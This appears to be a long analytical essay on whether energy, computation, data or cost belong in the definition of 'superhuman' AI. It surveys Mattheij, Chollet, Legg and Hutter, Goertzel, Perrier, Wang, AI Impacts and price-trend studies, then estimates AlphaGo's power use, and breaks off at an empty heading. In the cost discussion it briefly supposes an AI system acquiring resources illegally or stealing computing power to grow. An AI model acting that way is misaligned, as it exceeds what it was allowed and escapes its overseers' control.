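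Researchers should publish every participant's score, because an average doesn't show whether anyone beat the system. Suppose five people score 60 each on a test, and another five score 30, 40, 60, 75 and 95. Both groups average 60, but a system that scores 80 beats everyone in the first group and loses to the person who scored 95 in the second.

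## The case for putting efficiency in the definition

The comparisons so far have mostly ignored the resources each side used to reach its score. Some people think a machine's win counts for much less if the machine used far more resources than its human opponent. They give three main reasons: such a contest is unfair, doing a lot with a little is part of what intelligence means, and a machine that costs too much to run will change very little. These reasons favour counting different resources, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

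### A runner against a racing car

Jacques Mattheij's blog post *Another Way Of Looking At Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, published the week after AlphaGo won, compared the match to a race between a well-trained runner and a remote-controlled Formula 1 car. Most people would call that race unfair because the car uses so much more energy, and would want a handicap. Mattheij thought the Go match was no fairer, since by his estimate AlphaGo drew 50,000 times as much power as Lee's brain. He wanted to know when a computer would beat the human champion while using no more power than the champion. He thought winning such a match, fair "on a Joule-for-Joule basis", would be a much more important achievement than AlphaGo's.

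In his view, chess had reached this point in 2009, when the program Pocket Fritz matched Deep Blue's strength while running on a mobile phone. Deep Blue had used specially designed chips to examine about 200 million positions per second, and Pocket Fritz examined only a small fraction as many.

*research concept*, the web page of a project to build brain-like electronics, calls the Go champion's brain the real winner because it used only about 20 watts and could also plan dinner during the game.

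Mattheij's racing analogy supports only the weaker conclusion that the match was unfair. He accepts that the car is faster than the runner "in an absolute sense", and he doesn't deny that AlphaGo beat Lee. Whether a contest is fair depends on what it is supposed to test. Boxers fight in weight classes so that skill matters more and size matters less, but nobody doubts that the heavyweight champion would beat the flyweight champion.

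Fairness also doesn't explain why energy is the resource to equalise, since AlphaGo had far more practice than Lee and a large team of engineers had worked on it. Suppose one Go program runs on 20 watts but needs 100 million practice games, while another runs on a megawatt but needs only 10,000. Only the 20-watt program could pass Mattheij's test, but someone who thinks practice was AlphaGo's unfair advantage would consider the other program the fairer opponent. Human competitions offer no precedent for rationing energy either. Chess organisers, for example, limit thinking time and ban outside help, but not the energy players use.

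Mattheij also conflates energy and power, which can give different results. A watt is one joule per second, so a brain that runs on 20 watts uses 20 × 7,200 = 144,000 joules in two hours. A program that draws 1,000 watts but makes all its moves in two minutes uses 1,000 × 120 = 120,000 joules. The program would use less energy than the brain even though it draws fifty times as much power.

The fairness argument is more convincing if the aim is to learn whether a machine plays more cleverly or just has more equipment. Pocket Fritz is impressive because it played as well as Deep Blue after examining far fewer positions. But for that aim, the resource that matters is the number of positions examined, and energy is only a rough guide to it.

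### An imitation game with an energy meter

In the usual version of Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Adam Winchell thinks machines have already passed that test, so in *Can machines think efficiently?* (2025) he proposes an "energy efficient imitation game", which makes energy use part of the test.

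Winchell describes a game in which an interrogator must work out which of two players is a liar and which is a truthteller. The players sit together in another room, and the interrogator knows them only as X and Y and questions them through an intermediary. The truthteller may not lie, while the liar may say anything to pass for the truthteller. With each answer, the interrogator also learns how much energy the player spent on it, as measured by a device Winchell calls a psychoergometer, which uses the same unit for people and machines. Winchell then asks what will happen when a machine plays the liar, and how the energy readings will influence the interrogator.

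He adds the device because very different processes can produce the same text. A person could copy a machine's answer word for word. Nobody could detect this from the answer alone, but the energy used to produce it might reveal the source.

Winchell admits that the psychoergometer is impossible in practice, although he hopes that a simpler device could measure part of the energy. It also isn't obvious what a perfect device should measure. He thinks the energy required for an answer includes the energy needed to store the relevant knowledge, so the device would have to start measuring long before anyone asked the question.

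Even with a perfect meter, the game would reward a machine for resembling a human, not for being efficient. Winchell gives the example of adding 34,957 and 70,764, which takes a person about 30 seconds, or 600 joules at 20 watts. A pocket calculator gives the same answer almost at once and uses far less energy, so its lower reading would show that it was a machine. To win, a machine would do best to use about 600 joules, even if it had to waste most of them.

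Winchell's wider purpose is to help people choose the right tool, such as a calculator instead of a language model for arithmetic. He expects AGI to eventually become at least as energy efficient as humans on most tasks. But he thinks people will still want contact with other people, so he doesn't conclude that a machine should replace everyone who uses more energy than it does.

### Skill that a developer can buy

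Many definitions of intelligence measure only what a system achieves. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that under such a definition, two agents that always act alike get the same score, even if one needs infinitely more computation to choose its actions. The best-known definition of this kind, from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), deliberately leaves out resources. Other researchers consider resources essential. One entry in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) describes intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals.

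In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, makes a detailed case for counting efficiency, but the resource he counts is information. He argues that a developer can raise a system's skill at a known task either by building in knowledge of the task, which he calls priors, or by supplying more training data, which he calls experience.

His example is a hashtable, a simple way of storing data, which here holds a list of situations with a good response to each. Given a new situation, the program finds the most similar one on the list and gives the stored response. If the developer can generate unlimited data, the list can become so dense that every new situation closely resembles one on it. The program can then play a video game extremely well, but it has learned nothing that would help it with a different game.

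Chollet sees a similar problem in OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the team video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found reliable ways to beat it, much as amateurs later did with KataGo.

He thinks people read too much into such victories because they reason as they would about a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it very well must be good at learning and could probably have learned many other things. A chess program's skill doesn't support the same inference, because its developers may have built the skill in.

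Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes:

value × skill × difficulty/(priors + experience)

Value is how much we care about the task. Chollet defines difficulty, priors and experience in terms of the shortest computer program that can do the task well enough. Suppose that program is 1,000 bits long:

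- Priors are the fraction of the program that the system's starting state already supplies.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, divided by the length of the program. If a slow learner needs the same lesson several times, each repetition counts.
- Difficulty is the fraction of the program that someone would still have to supply if they already had the system's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. It is high when the test demands something that training didn't.

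Two hypothetical systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.4. Both start with 200 of the 1,000 bits, but one needs 300 bits of experience and the other needs 600. If value and skill are both 1, the faster learner scores 0.4/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8 and the slower one scores 0.4/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5. Chollet averages such scores over all the tasks and lowers them for systems that sometimes fail to learn.

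Energy doesn't appear in the formula. Chollet says others might add energy, time and computation for particular purposes, and notes that a system that needs little information will often use little energy too. But a system that drew a megawatt could still be highly intelligent by his definition, as long as it learned a lot from a few examples. His argument supports counting learning efficiency, but gives little support to Mattheij's demand for equal energy use.

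Chollet's argument is also about intelligence rather than performance. He considers skill a good measure of success when the goal is only to build a machine that does the task. He could therefore accept that a program is superhuman at Dota 2 and still deny that it is intelligent.

### A table that plays perfectly

Chess players already use something like Chollet's hashtable. Programmers have built tables that give the correct result of every legal position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings, by working backwards from checkmate. A program that looks up its moves in these tables plays such endings perfectly, including some wins that take more than 500 moves. It meets the best-human standard for these endings, but many people would hesitate to call it skilful.

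Neither energy use nor practice explains the hesitation. Looking up a move takes very little electricity, so the tables would compare well with a grandmaster on energy use if we ignored the energy used to build them. They would also look very efficient if we measured learning by the number of practice games, because their builders needed none, only the rules and a lot of computing.

Chollet's formula deals with this case because it also counts priors and difficulty. The rules and the method of working backwards already determine the whole solution, so priors are 1, difficulty is 0, and the tables score 0.

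But Chollet's formula measures only the length of the shortest successful program, not its running time. A short program could play chess perfectly by trying every continuation to the end, if it had a computer far larger than anyone could build. The formula doesn't count all that calculation, yet a large part of what we admire in a good chess player is the ability to ignore most of the possible moves.

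This is a reason to count computation as well as experience, but not to count energy. Deep Blue's program would use less energy on more efficient chips, but it would examine the same positions and play no more cleverly.

### Dividing by computation or by watts

Ben Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, puts computation directly into the definition. His "pragmatic general intelligence" is how well an agent can be expected to achieve goals, averaged over the goals and environments that matter. "Efficient pragmatic general intelligence" adjusts this for the computation the agent uses. Following the definition in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), and leaving out the time allowed for each goal, we can write it as:

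Σ ν(μ) × γ(g) × η(Q) × V/Q

The sum runs over environments μ, goals g and amounts of computation Q. ν(μ) and γ(g) are weights for how likely each environment and goal is. η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses the amount Q, and V is how well the agent achieves the goal.

If intelligence is measured as performance divided by computation, an agent that achieves 90% of a goal with 100 units of computation scores 0.9/100 = 0.009, and one that achieves 30% with 10 units scores 0.3/10 = 0.03. The second agent counts as more than three times as intelligent, although it achieves a third as much. By the same measure, a Go program that played terrible moves with almost no computation might outscore KataGo. A definition of "superhuman" that divides performance by resources therefore also has to set a minimum level of performance.

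Elija Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, avoids the problem by keeping intelligence and energy separate. Perrier first calculates an intelligence score, I, by adding up a system's results on a fixed set of tasks, with more weight for the harder ones. The system's power use, P, comes in only afterwards:

Φ = P/I

A lower Φ means a more efficient system. If a person on 20 watts scores 0.5 and a machine on 1,000 watts scores 0.9, the person uses 40 watts per unit of intelligence and the machine uses about 1,111. The machine is more intelligent but less efficient than the person.

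Perrier also derives a physical lower limit for Φ. By a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer discovered, erasing one bit of information takes at least c = kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The limit is:

Φ ≥ cF/(ατ)

F is how many times more energy the hardware uses than the theoretical minimum, α is the most intelligence a system can get from one irreversible operation, such as erasing a bit, and τ is how long the system works. A designer can therefore improve efficiency with better hardware, which lowers F, or better algorithms, which raise α. The result depends on Perrier's assumption that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations, and Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how generally this approach applies.

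One of Perrier's examples shows why it would be odd to make energy part of the meaning of "superhuman". The same neural network runs on an ordinary processor, a graphics chip and a brain-inspired chip. It does the same calculations on each, but uses less energy on the graphics chip than on the ordinary processor, and least on the brain-inspired chip. If "superhuman" required a low Φ, moving the network to a different chip could make it superhuman without making its answers any more accurate.

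*Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026) adds that the hardware used to train a system and the hardware used to run it may waste very different amounts of energy.

### Adapting with too little time

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system must have limited processing power, face deadlines, and accept tasks that its designers didn't foresee. Wang thus treats scarcity as the condition in which intelligence operates, rather than giving systems credit for using fewer resources.

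The resource Wang mainly has in mind is time. If a program knows a procedure that solves a problem and has the resources to run it to the end, he calls this computation, not intelligence. The chess tables are a clear example. But a system that draws a megawatt can still count as intelligent if it has too little time to consider every possibility and has to learn from past experience what to try.

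Wang counts the attempt to adapt, not its success, so a system that lost every game it played could still be intelligent by his definition. A published reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that success at tasks should matter slightly more, as it does when we describe animals or human experts. *State of AI at the dawn of 2021* (Hammer and Lofthouse, 2021) reports that Wang's definition got more agreement than any other in a survey with 567 participants, but some respondents objected to the resource constraint.

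Wang's definition also leaves little room for the idea of superintelligence. He agrees that machines will probably overtake people if intelligence means the set of problems a system can solve, because that set keeps growing for machines and stays roughly the same for humans. But he defines intelligence as a principle for coping with scarcity. A machine that follows this principle might be more powerful than we are, but it would have the same kind of intelligence. His definition therefore can't be used to judge whether a program is superhuman at Go.

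*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes judging AI systems by how quickly they adapt to new tasks. It argues that measuring how quickly a system learns makes more sense than continually adding tests, because there is no end to the skills someone could test. The system must also adapt successfully and be able to learn useful tasks that people can't do.

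A program can learn quickly and still need a lot of experience. Suppose one program masters a game in a day by playing a million practice games, and another takes a month but plays only a thousand. The first does better under the 2026 proposal, and the second does better under Chollet's definition. AlphaGo improved within months but needed an enormous number of games, so it does much better on speed than on experience.

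A developer can also buy speed. If doubling the number of processors halves the training time, the system adapts twice as fast with the same learning method. A comparison of adaptation speeds is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows how much computing power each system had.

Researchers haven't settled on any of these definitions. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) reviews six approaches, including learning efficiency and adaptation. Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions.

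### Better and more cheaply

Someone who wants to predict when machines will replace workers needs to know what the machines will cost. This practical argument for counting efficiency doesn't require any theory of intelligence.

Surveys of AI experts in 2016 and 2022 included cost in their definition of "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (AI Impacts, 2014, later updated). The experts had to ignore any built-in advantage of being human, as in jury service, and judge whether machines could do the work, not whether employers would adopt them.

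The survey's definition requires machines to work both better and more cheaply than people. A machine that could do everything a person does but cost ten billion dollars a year would not meet it, and neither would one that was much cheaper than a person but slightly worse. AI Impacts gives the example of machines that replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts for far less money. Those machines would not meet the definition either, so it is a stricter test than whether machines can replace workers.

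Cost matters for some practical questions but not others. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that matches humans at any cost from AI that does so for what a human would cost. The second kind matters for employment and economic growth, because those effects require large numbers of machines. But even an extremely expensive system might acquire resources illegally and cause destruction, and people might react strongly to its existence. For questions like these, a definition that excluded the system until it became cheap would apply dangerously late.

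The length of the delay depends on how quickly the cost falls. If a system initially costs 1,000 times as much as a worker and its cost halves every year, it will take about ten years to match the worker's pay. If the cost falls tenfold each year, it will take three. AI Impacts noted that few AI applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggests a short delay, but thought it hard to draw useful conclusions about more expensive systems.

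The AI 2027 scenario, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, includes speed and computing power in its definition of a "superhuman coder". The system must complete the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for each of its human research engineers, using only 5% of its computing power.

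Under this definition of a superhuman coder, a company with 200 research engineers must be able to run 6,000 copies of the program on a limited share of its computers. If each copy does the work of 30 of the best engineers, together they do the work of 180,000. The limit on computing matters because AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. A program that wrote better code than any human but used all of the company's computers would leave none for experiments, and it would not meet the definition.

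This definition combines the best-human standard with limits on time and computing, but it doesn't limit how much the system practised or how much energy it used to learn. That makes sense for forecasting, because a company that already has a superhuman coder doesn't need to care whether the coder learned from a thousand programs or a billion. Learning efficiency would matter in practice if the work changed so often that the system had to keep learning new skills, since each round of training would take time and money.

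The resource worth counting is therefore whichever one the user is short of: money for most employers, computing for an AI company, or battery power for someone running a program on a phone. The exact thresholds are partly arbitrary. A coder 20 times as fast as the best engineer would fail the AI 2027 definition but would still transform the company using it. A system can also come to qualify just because computing gets cheaper. That would be strange in a definition of skill, but it suits forecasters, who want to predict when companies will be able to afford many such systems.

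## The case for keeping efficiency out of the definition

People who want to leave efficiency out of the definition usually agree that efficiency matters. But they treat how well a system performs and the resources it uses as separate facts, and they want "superhuman" to describe only performance.

### A measure of intelligence that ignores cost

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter worked out the most exact version of this view in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it as:

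Υ(π) = Σ 2^(-K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses an action based on what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, that responds to the agent's actions and gives out rewards. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
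- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for more.

An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. An agent that earns half the reward in the first adds more than 500 times as much to its score as it would by earning the full reward in the second. Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it could only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

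The formula has no term for energy, money or computing time. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected reward, gets the highest possible score, even though no computer could run it. Nobody can calculate K exactly either, so the formula defines intelligence but isn't a practical test of it.

Legg and Hutter consider resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited resources are unavoidable in the physical world, every real agent already has to cope with them, and the definition needn't mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to say that the machines built with it weren't intelligent. They also argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

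They say a key goal of AI research is to get the most intelligence from each unit of computing, but they think "efficiency of intelligence" is a different quantity from intelligence.

Their measure does reward one kind of efficiency, because an agent that learns quickly collects more reward. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0.01 for each correct answer over 100 rounds. An agent that works out the rule after 10 rounds collects about 0.90, and one that needs 60 rounds collects about 0.40, however much electricity each uses. This partly meets Chollet's demand that a definition count learning efficiency. But the formula doesn't account for what the agent learned before the first round, so a developer can still raise the score with more training beforehand.

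A developer could also, in theory, get a high score with a gigantic version of Chollet's hashtable. The philosopher Ned Block challenged any test based only on behaviour by describing a similar machine, which could hold a conversation by looking up its replies. Legg and Hutter reply that if an agent does well in a huge range of environments, they "simply do not care whether the agent is efficient". Chollet's formula gives no credit for that kind of skill, so they disagree with him about what intelligence is.

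This matters little in practice, however, because nobody could build the table. With two possible observations per round, 100 rounds can unfold in 2^100 ways, or about 10^30, and the table would need an entry for each. A system that does well in many environments has to be fairly efficient to be physically possible, which supports the claim that an efficiency requirement is unnecessary.

### Capabilities, not processes

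Morris and colleagues reach a similar position on practical grounds. Their first principle for defining AGI is "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes," which means judging a system by what it can accomplish, not by how it does so. An AGI therefore doesn't have to think the way people do or be conscious.

They don't discuss energy under this principle, so applying it to energy is an inference. It seems a natural one, because the electricity a system uses is part of how it gets its answers. But someone could reply that doing a task with little energy is itself a capability. A phone that translates speech all day on one battery can help a hiker who has no signal and so can't reach a data centre.

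Another principle from Morris and colleagues is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". Under it, a system that has demonstrated an ability counts as having it, even if legal, ethical or social obstacles prevent its use. They don't list cost among these obstacles, but a high price can also keep a working system out of use.

### New chips, old birds and toilet breaks

A power limit would have the same odd result for a Go program as for Perrier's neural network, because a more efficient chip could make the program superhuman without changing any of its moves.

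Performance can depend on hardware too. In a game with a clock, a faster chip lets a program search further, which alone may be enough to overtake the best human. But the program then plays better moves, so calling it "superhuman" reflects a change in skill.

We don't usually judge ability by the resources it requires. An airliner is faster than a migrating bird, even though it burns many tonnes of fuel on an ocean crossing that some birds make on stored fat. Chess players become grandmasters by getting good enough results, whether they studied for five years or twenty. We may call the one who needed five years more talented, but that doesn't make them the stronger player.

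These examples are better used against the view that a program isn't superhuman at Go because it used too much electricity. They don't count against Chollet, who separates skill from intelligence.

In a Go forum thread called *Will AI ever beat humans at Go with energy parity?*, one member complained that AlphaGo had used thousands of processors to beat Lee Sedol, while a brain needs only 20 to 25 watts. Another, alphaville, joked that humans should also get only as many toilet breaks as machines need, and called this "WC break time parity". As the joke implies, there is no obvious reason to equalise energy and nothing else, and this also counts against Mattheij's proposal.

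They also disagreed about how much energy the human uses. A member called Krama argued that a brain can't work without a body, and estimated from a diet of 2,500 calories a day that the whole player runs on about 116 watts. Another member replied that much of what the brain does has nothing to do with Go, so even 20 watts might be too many. A program that drew 60 watts would break the rule if we counted only the brain but satisfy it if we counted the whole body. Members even disputed whether batteries counted as outside help. Krama said that if they did, the human should have to starve for days before the match, because food is also an outside source of energy.

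These disputes matter only when a program's energy use is close to a person's. A program that draws 50,000 watts uses far more than its opponent by any of these methods. The toilet-break argument is more damaging because it applies however large the difference is.

### Results that somebody has to pay for only once

For some purposes, whether a system can do something at all matters more than what it costs to run. Once a system has found a mathematical proof, for example, anybody can check and use it, so the cost of finding it doesn't recur. Genewein and colleagues list several recent AI results that they expect to become much cheaper to produce. One is a proof about the equations that describe flowing fluids. Another is a search that found nearly a thousand flaws in the widely used Linux operating system that could let someone with limited access to a computer take control of it.

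The Linux search shows why the same argument applies to danger. An attacker needs to find a flaw only once to use it against many computers, and a government might pay millions for it. If a safety agency decided that a system wasn't superhuman at hacking because each run cost too much, it would be ignoring the people most able to pay.

But cost still affects how many people can misuse a system. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, warn that a powerful capability may become available to malicious people once it needs very few resources. A safety agency therefore needs to know what a system can do, to judge whether the danger exists, and what it costs, to judge how far the danger could spread.

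### Reporting both

One compromise is to define "superhuman" by performance alone and report the cost next to it. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) similarly distinguishes AI that is human-level "at any cost", which may be slow and expensive, from AI that is human-level "at human cost", which must also be usable in the same situations as a person.

AI Impacts applies the "at human cost" standard to jobs, economic growth and, as long as the developers are acting legitimately, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems faster and faster. A company that has to pay for its AI researchers can't employ many of them if they are very expensive, but a system that steals its computing power isn't limited by that expense.

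AI Impacts calls a system superhuman if it is "meaningfully more capable than a human-level system". This definition doesn't mention cost, but "human-level" can mean human-level "at any cost" or "at human cost", so "superhuman" is ambiguous too. Writers who use this definition should therefore say which they mean.

One contributor to an online forum has proposed rating systems on two axes, strength and effort. Strength runs from beating the average person, through beating the average expert and then nearly everyone, to beating everyone. Effort runs from a negligible cost, through roughly what a person would charge, to astronomical sums. A program could then be rated as beating everyone at enormous expense, and nobody would have to decide whether the expense cancelled out the strength. The best-human and typical-human standards are both points on the strength axis, so the scheme does not settle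 which of them should define "superhuman".

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues show how somebody choosing a system could combine the two facts. They list eight kinds of resources, including data, expert knowledge, human help, computing and time. In the simplest case, a system's usefulness is:

U = B(ψ) - ΣC(r)

B(ψ) is the benefit the user gets from performance ψ, and ΣC(r) is the total cost of the resources, each with its own cost function. Unlike a ratio of performance to cost, this formula doesn't give a high score to a useless system just because it is almost free.

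Here is an example with three made-up systems and the best human expert. The last four columns show the benefit minus the cost per attempt, depending on how much a solved problem is worth to the user:

| | Problems solved | Cost per attempt | Worth $20 | Worth $100 | Worth $1,000 | Worth $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | $200 | -$181 | -$105 | $750 | $4,550 |
| System B | 80% | $10 | $6 | $70 | $790 | $3,990 |
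| System C | 60% | $0.50 | $11.50 | $59.50 | $599.50 | $2,999.50 |
| Best expert | 90% | $100 | -$82 | -$10 | $800 | $4,400 |

Of the three systems, A solves the most problems and C is the cheapest. C is the best choice if a solution is worth $20, B if it is worth $100, the human expert if it is worth $1,000, and A if it is worth $5,000. Yet only A outperforms the best expert, and it does so in all four cases. If "superhuman" depended on usefulness, A would be superhuman for a user who values a solution at $5,000 but not for one who values it at $1,000.

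When users want different things, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues recommend plotting performance against resources and looking for the Pareto front, the set of systems that no other system beats on one measure without doing worse on another. A, B and C are all on the front. A fourth system that solved 75% of the problems for $30 would not be on the front, because B solves more for less money.

They drew such a plot for DeepMind's Go programs, using playing strength, computing and the strength of the human players each program had learned from. The version that beat Fan Hui was not on the front, because AlphaGo Zero was stronger, needed less computing and learned without human games. AlphaZero wasn't on the front either, although many people considered it a breakthrough because it could also play chess and shogi. The plot had no axis for the number of games a program could play, so even a report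 of both strength and computing can leave out what is most interesting about a system.

Measuring efficiency also requires deciding whose resources to count. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of automated call centres, which save the company money on staff but use up its customers' time and patience. The system looks efficient if the formula includes only the company's costs.

### What "can do" means with an unlimited budget

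If efficiency doesn't count, some unimpressive programs seem to qualify as superhuman, such as a short chess program that tries every continuation on an impossibly large computer. Anyone who calls a system superhuman regardless of how much computation it uses therefore needs a way to exclude such programs.

The usual answer is to count only what a system has done. When Morris and colleagues say that potential is enough, they mean an ability that somebody has demonstrated, and nobody can demonstrate what a program would do on a computer that can't exist. "At any cost" then covers only resources that someone has used.

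A large real budget can still make a weak system look strong. Suppose a system solves a type of problem 1% of the time. If it makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 - 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. Whether this counts as an ability depends on whether the system can identify the successful attempt. A program that searches for mathematical proofs can check each one and discard the failures, so 500 attempts make it reliable at finding proofs. A system that makes 500 guesses at a diagnosis and can't identify the right one doesn't help the patient.

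A claim of superhuman performance doesn't need to require efficiency, but it does need to state the computing power used and the time limit. "Beats every human at Go with one minute per move on a laptop" and "beats every human at Go on 1,000 processors" are both clear claims, and a program can satisfy the second without satisfying the first.

### Whether an expensive ability stays expensive

Another objection is that an ability nobody can afford to use may change nothing. A system that diagnosed diseases better than any doctor but cost $10 million per patient would have almost no effect on medicine. Defenders of a definition that leaves out cost can agree, and reply that the price will probably fall.

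In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Since 2023, that price has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year. For example, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a difficult science exam in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. The price falls fastest just after a system first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to less than fivefold a year two years later.

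Genewein and colleagues estimate, more cautiously, that improvements in chips and algorithms alone will cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. If that continues, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They acknowledge that the saving may be smaller if useful work requires ever larger models, for instance because attackers and defenders in cybersecurity keep trying to outspend each other.

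However, the newest abilities are getting more expensive. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, while the price of running the most capable models rose three- to eighteenfold a year. On one science test, about half of the improvement in scores was associated with higher spending. A definition that required a low price would therefore tend to exclude the best systems when they first appeared and admit them later, once they were cheaper but no better. Gundlach and colleagues want evaluators to publish the cost of running each test, so that readers can tell whether a higher score reflects better technology or more spending.

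The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that high costs per use will persist, because recent models gain much of their ability by thinking for longer every time someone uses them, whereas a company can spread training costs over all its users. Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, accepts that costs per use can be significant at first but doubts that they will last, because the price of a fixed ability falls quickly.

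All these estimates rely on test scores, but buyers want finished work. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares several ways of measuring prices in 2025 and 2026. The advertised price of an unchanged model fell by only about 10% a year, while quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling. Models that reason at length before answering used more tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for, and the increase outweighed the lower price per token.

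One reader of Roodman and Bye's article similarly argued that people who use AI for real work also pay for failed attempts, checking, and someone to approve the result. Another suggested that prices are low partly because investors are covering AI companies' losses, in which case some of the fall in prices might not last.

These differences matter for System A, which costs $200 per attempt when the best expert charges $100. It would match the expert's price in about three months if its price fell thirteenfold a year, in six months if it fell fourfold a year, and in about a year if it halved each year. If the price of a completed task stayed flat, System A would never match the expert's price. Falling prices are therefore a good reply for abilities that resemble a test, but a weaker one for long, open-ended work.

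## What AlphaGo and other game systems consumed

Mattheij's claim that AlphaGo drew 50,000 times as much power as Lee Sedol's brain contains an arithmetic mistake and probably describes the wrong hardware. DeepMind's figures suggest a ratio between about 200 and 1,100. Within two years of the match, the power consumption of Go programs had come much closer to a human's, and by 2019 one program had learned the game with less energy than Lee's brain had used in his life up to the match.

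### Three descriptions of the hardware

The published descriptions of AlphaGo mention three kinds of processor. CPUs (central processing units) are general-purpose processors. GPUs (graphics processing units) do many calculations at once, which suits neural networks. TPUs (tensor processing units) are chips Google designed for neural networks.

DeepMind first described AlphaGo in *Nature* in January 2016. The paper gives 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs for the version that ran on many machines and beat Fan Hui (Silver, 2016). Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* applied the same numbers to the match in Seoul two months later. The Economist's *Showdown* (2016) reported that AlphaGo used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs against Lee. Those numbers match the largest setup in the January paper's test of how much AlphaGo improved with more hardware.

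DeepMind's 2017 paper *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, says the version that beat Lee used 48 TPUs instead of GPUs. Google Cloud also says that TPUs powered AlphaGo in that match. The press figures were therefore wrong about the GPUs, although the paper doesn't say how many CPUs were used alongside the TPUs.

Popular estimates of AlphaGo's power use nearly all start from the older counts. Malik, a technology writer, passes on an estimate of 300 kilowatts (kW) by Kaushik Roy of Purdue University. A web page called *AlphaGo uses more power than 3000 humans* arrives at 600 kW. The estimates compare as follows:

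| Estimate | Chips | Power per chip | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member in *Will AI ever beat humans at Go with energy parity?* | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 100 W and 250 W | about 160 kW |
| *research concept* | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | not given | 200 kW |
| Roy, in Malik | not given | not given | 300 kW |
| *AlphaGo uses more power than 3000 humans* | 2,000 CPUs | 300 W | 600 kW |
| Mattheij | 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs | 200 W | about 1,000 kW |

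Mattheij's total doesn't follow from his inputs. He assumes 2,200 chips at 200 watts each, which makes 440,000 watts, or 22,000 times the brain's 20 watts. He may have added power for cooling, but he doesn't mention it.

*AlphaGo uses more power than 3000 humans* has the opposite problem. At 100 watts per person, 600 kW is the consumption of 6,000 people. The page also puts the electricity bill at €600 an hour, about the cost of six skilled workers. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill would be €60 an hour, so the machine would use thousands of times as much power as a person, but its electricity would cost less than the €100 an hour the page gives for one skilled worker.

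These estimates probably share a bigger mistake, which is to count each "CPU" as a whole processor chip. Silver also describes a version of AlphaGo that ran on a single machine with "48 CPUs, and 8 GPUs". An ordinary server doesn't hold 48 processor chips, so "CPU" here almost certainly means a core, one of several processing units on a chip, or something smaller still. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical Google server of the period as having two processor chips, each with 18 cores and rated at 145 watts. If AlphaGo's CPUs were cores like these, 1,920 of them would fit on 107 chips and draw about 15.5 kW. At the 200 watts per CPU that Mattheij assumed, they would draw 384 kW.

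### From 40 kilowatts to one machine

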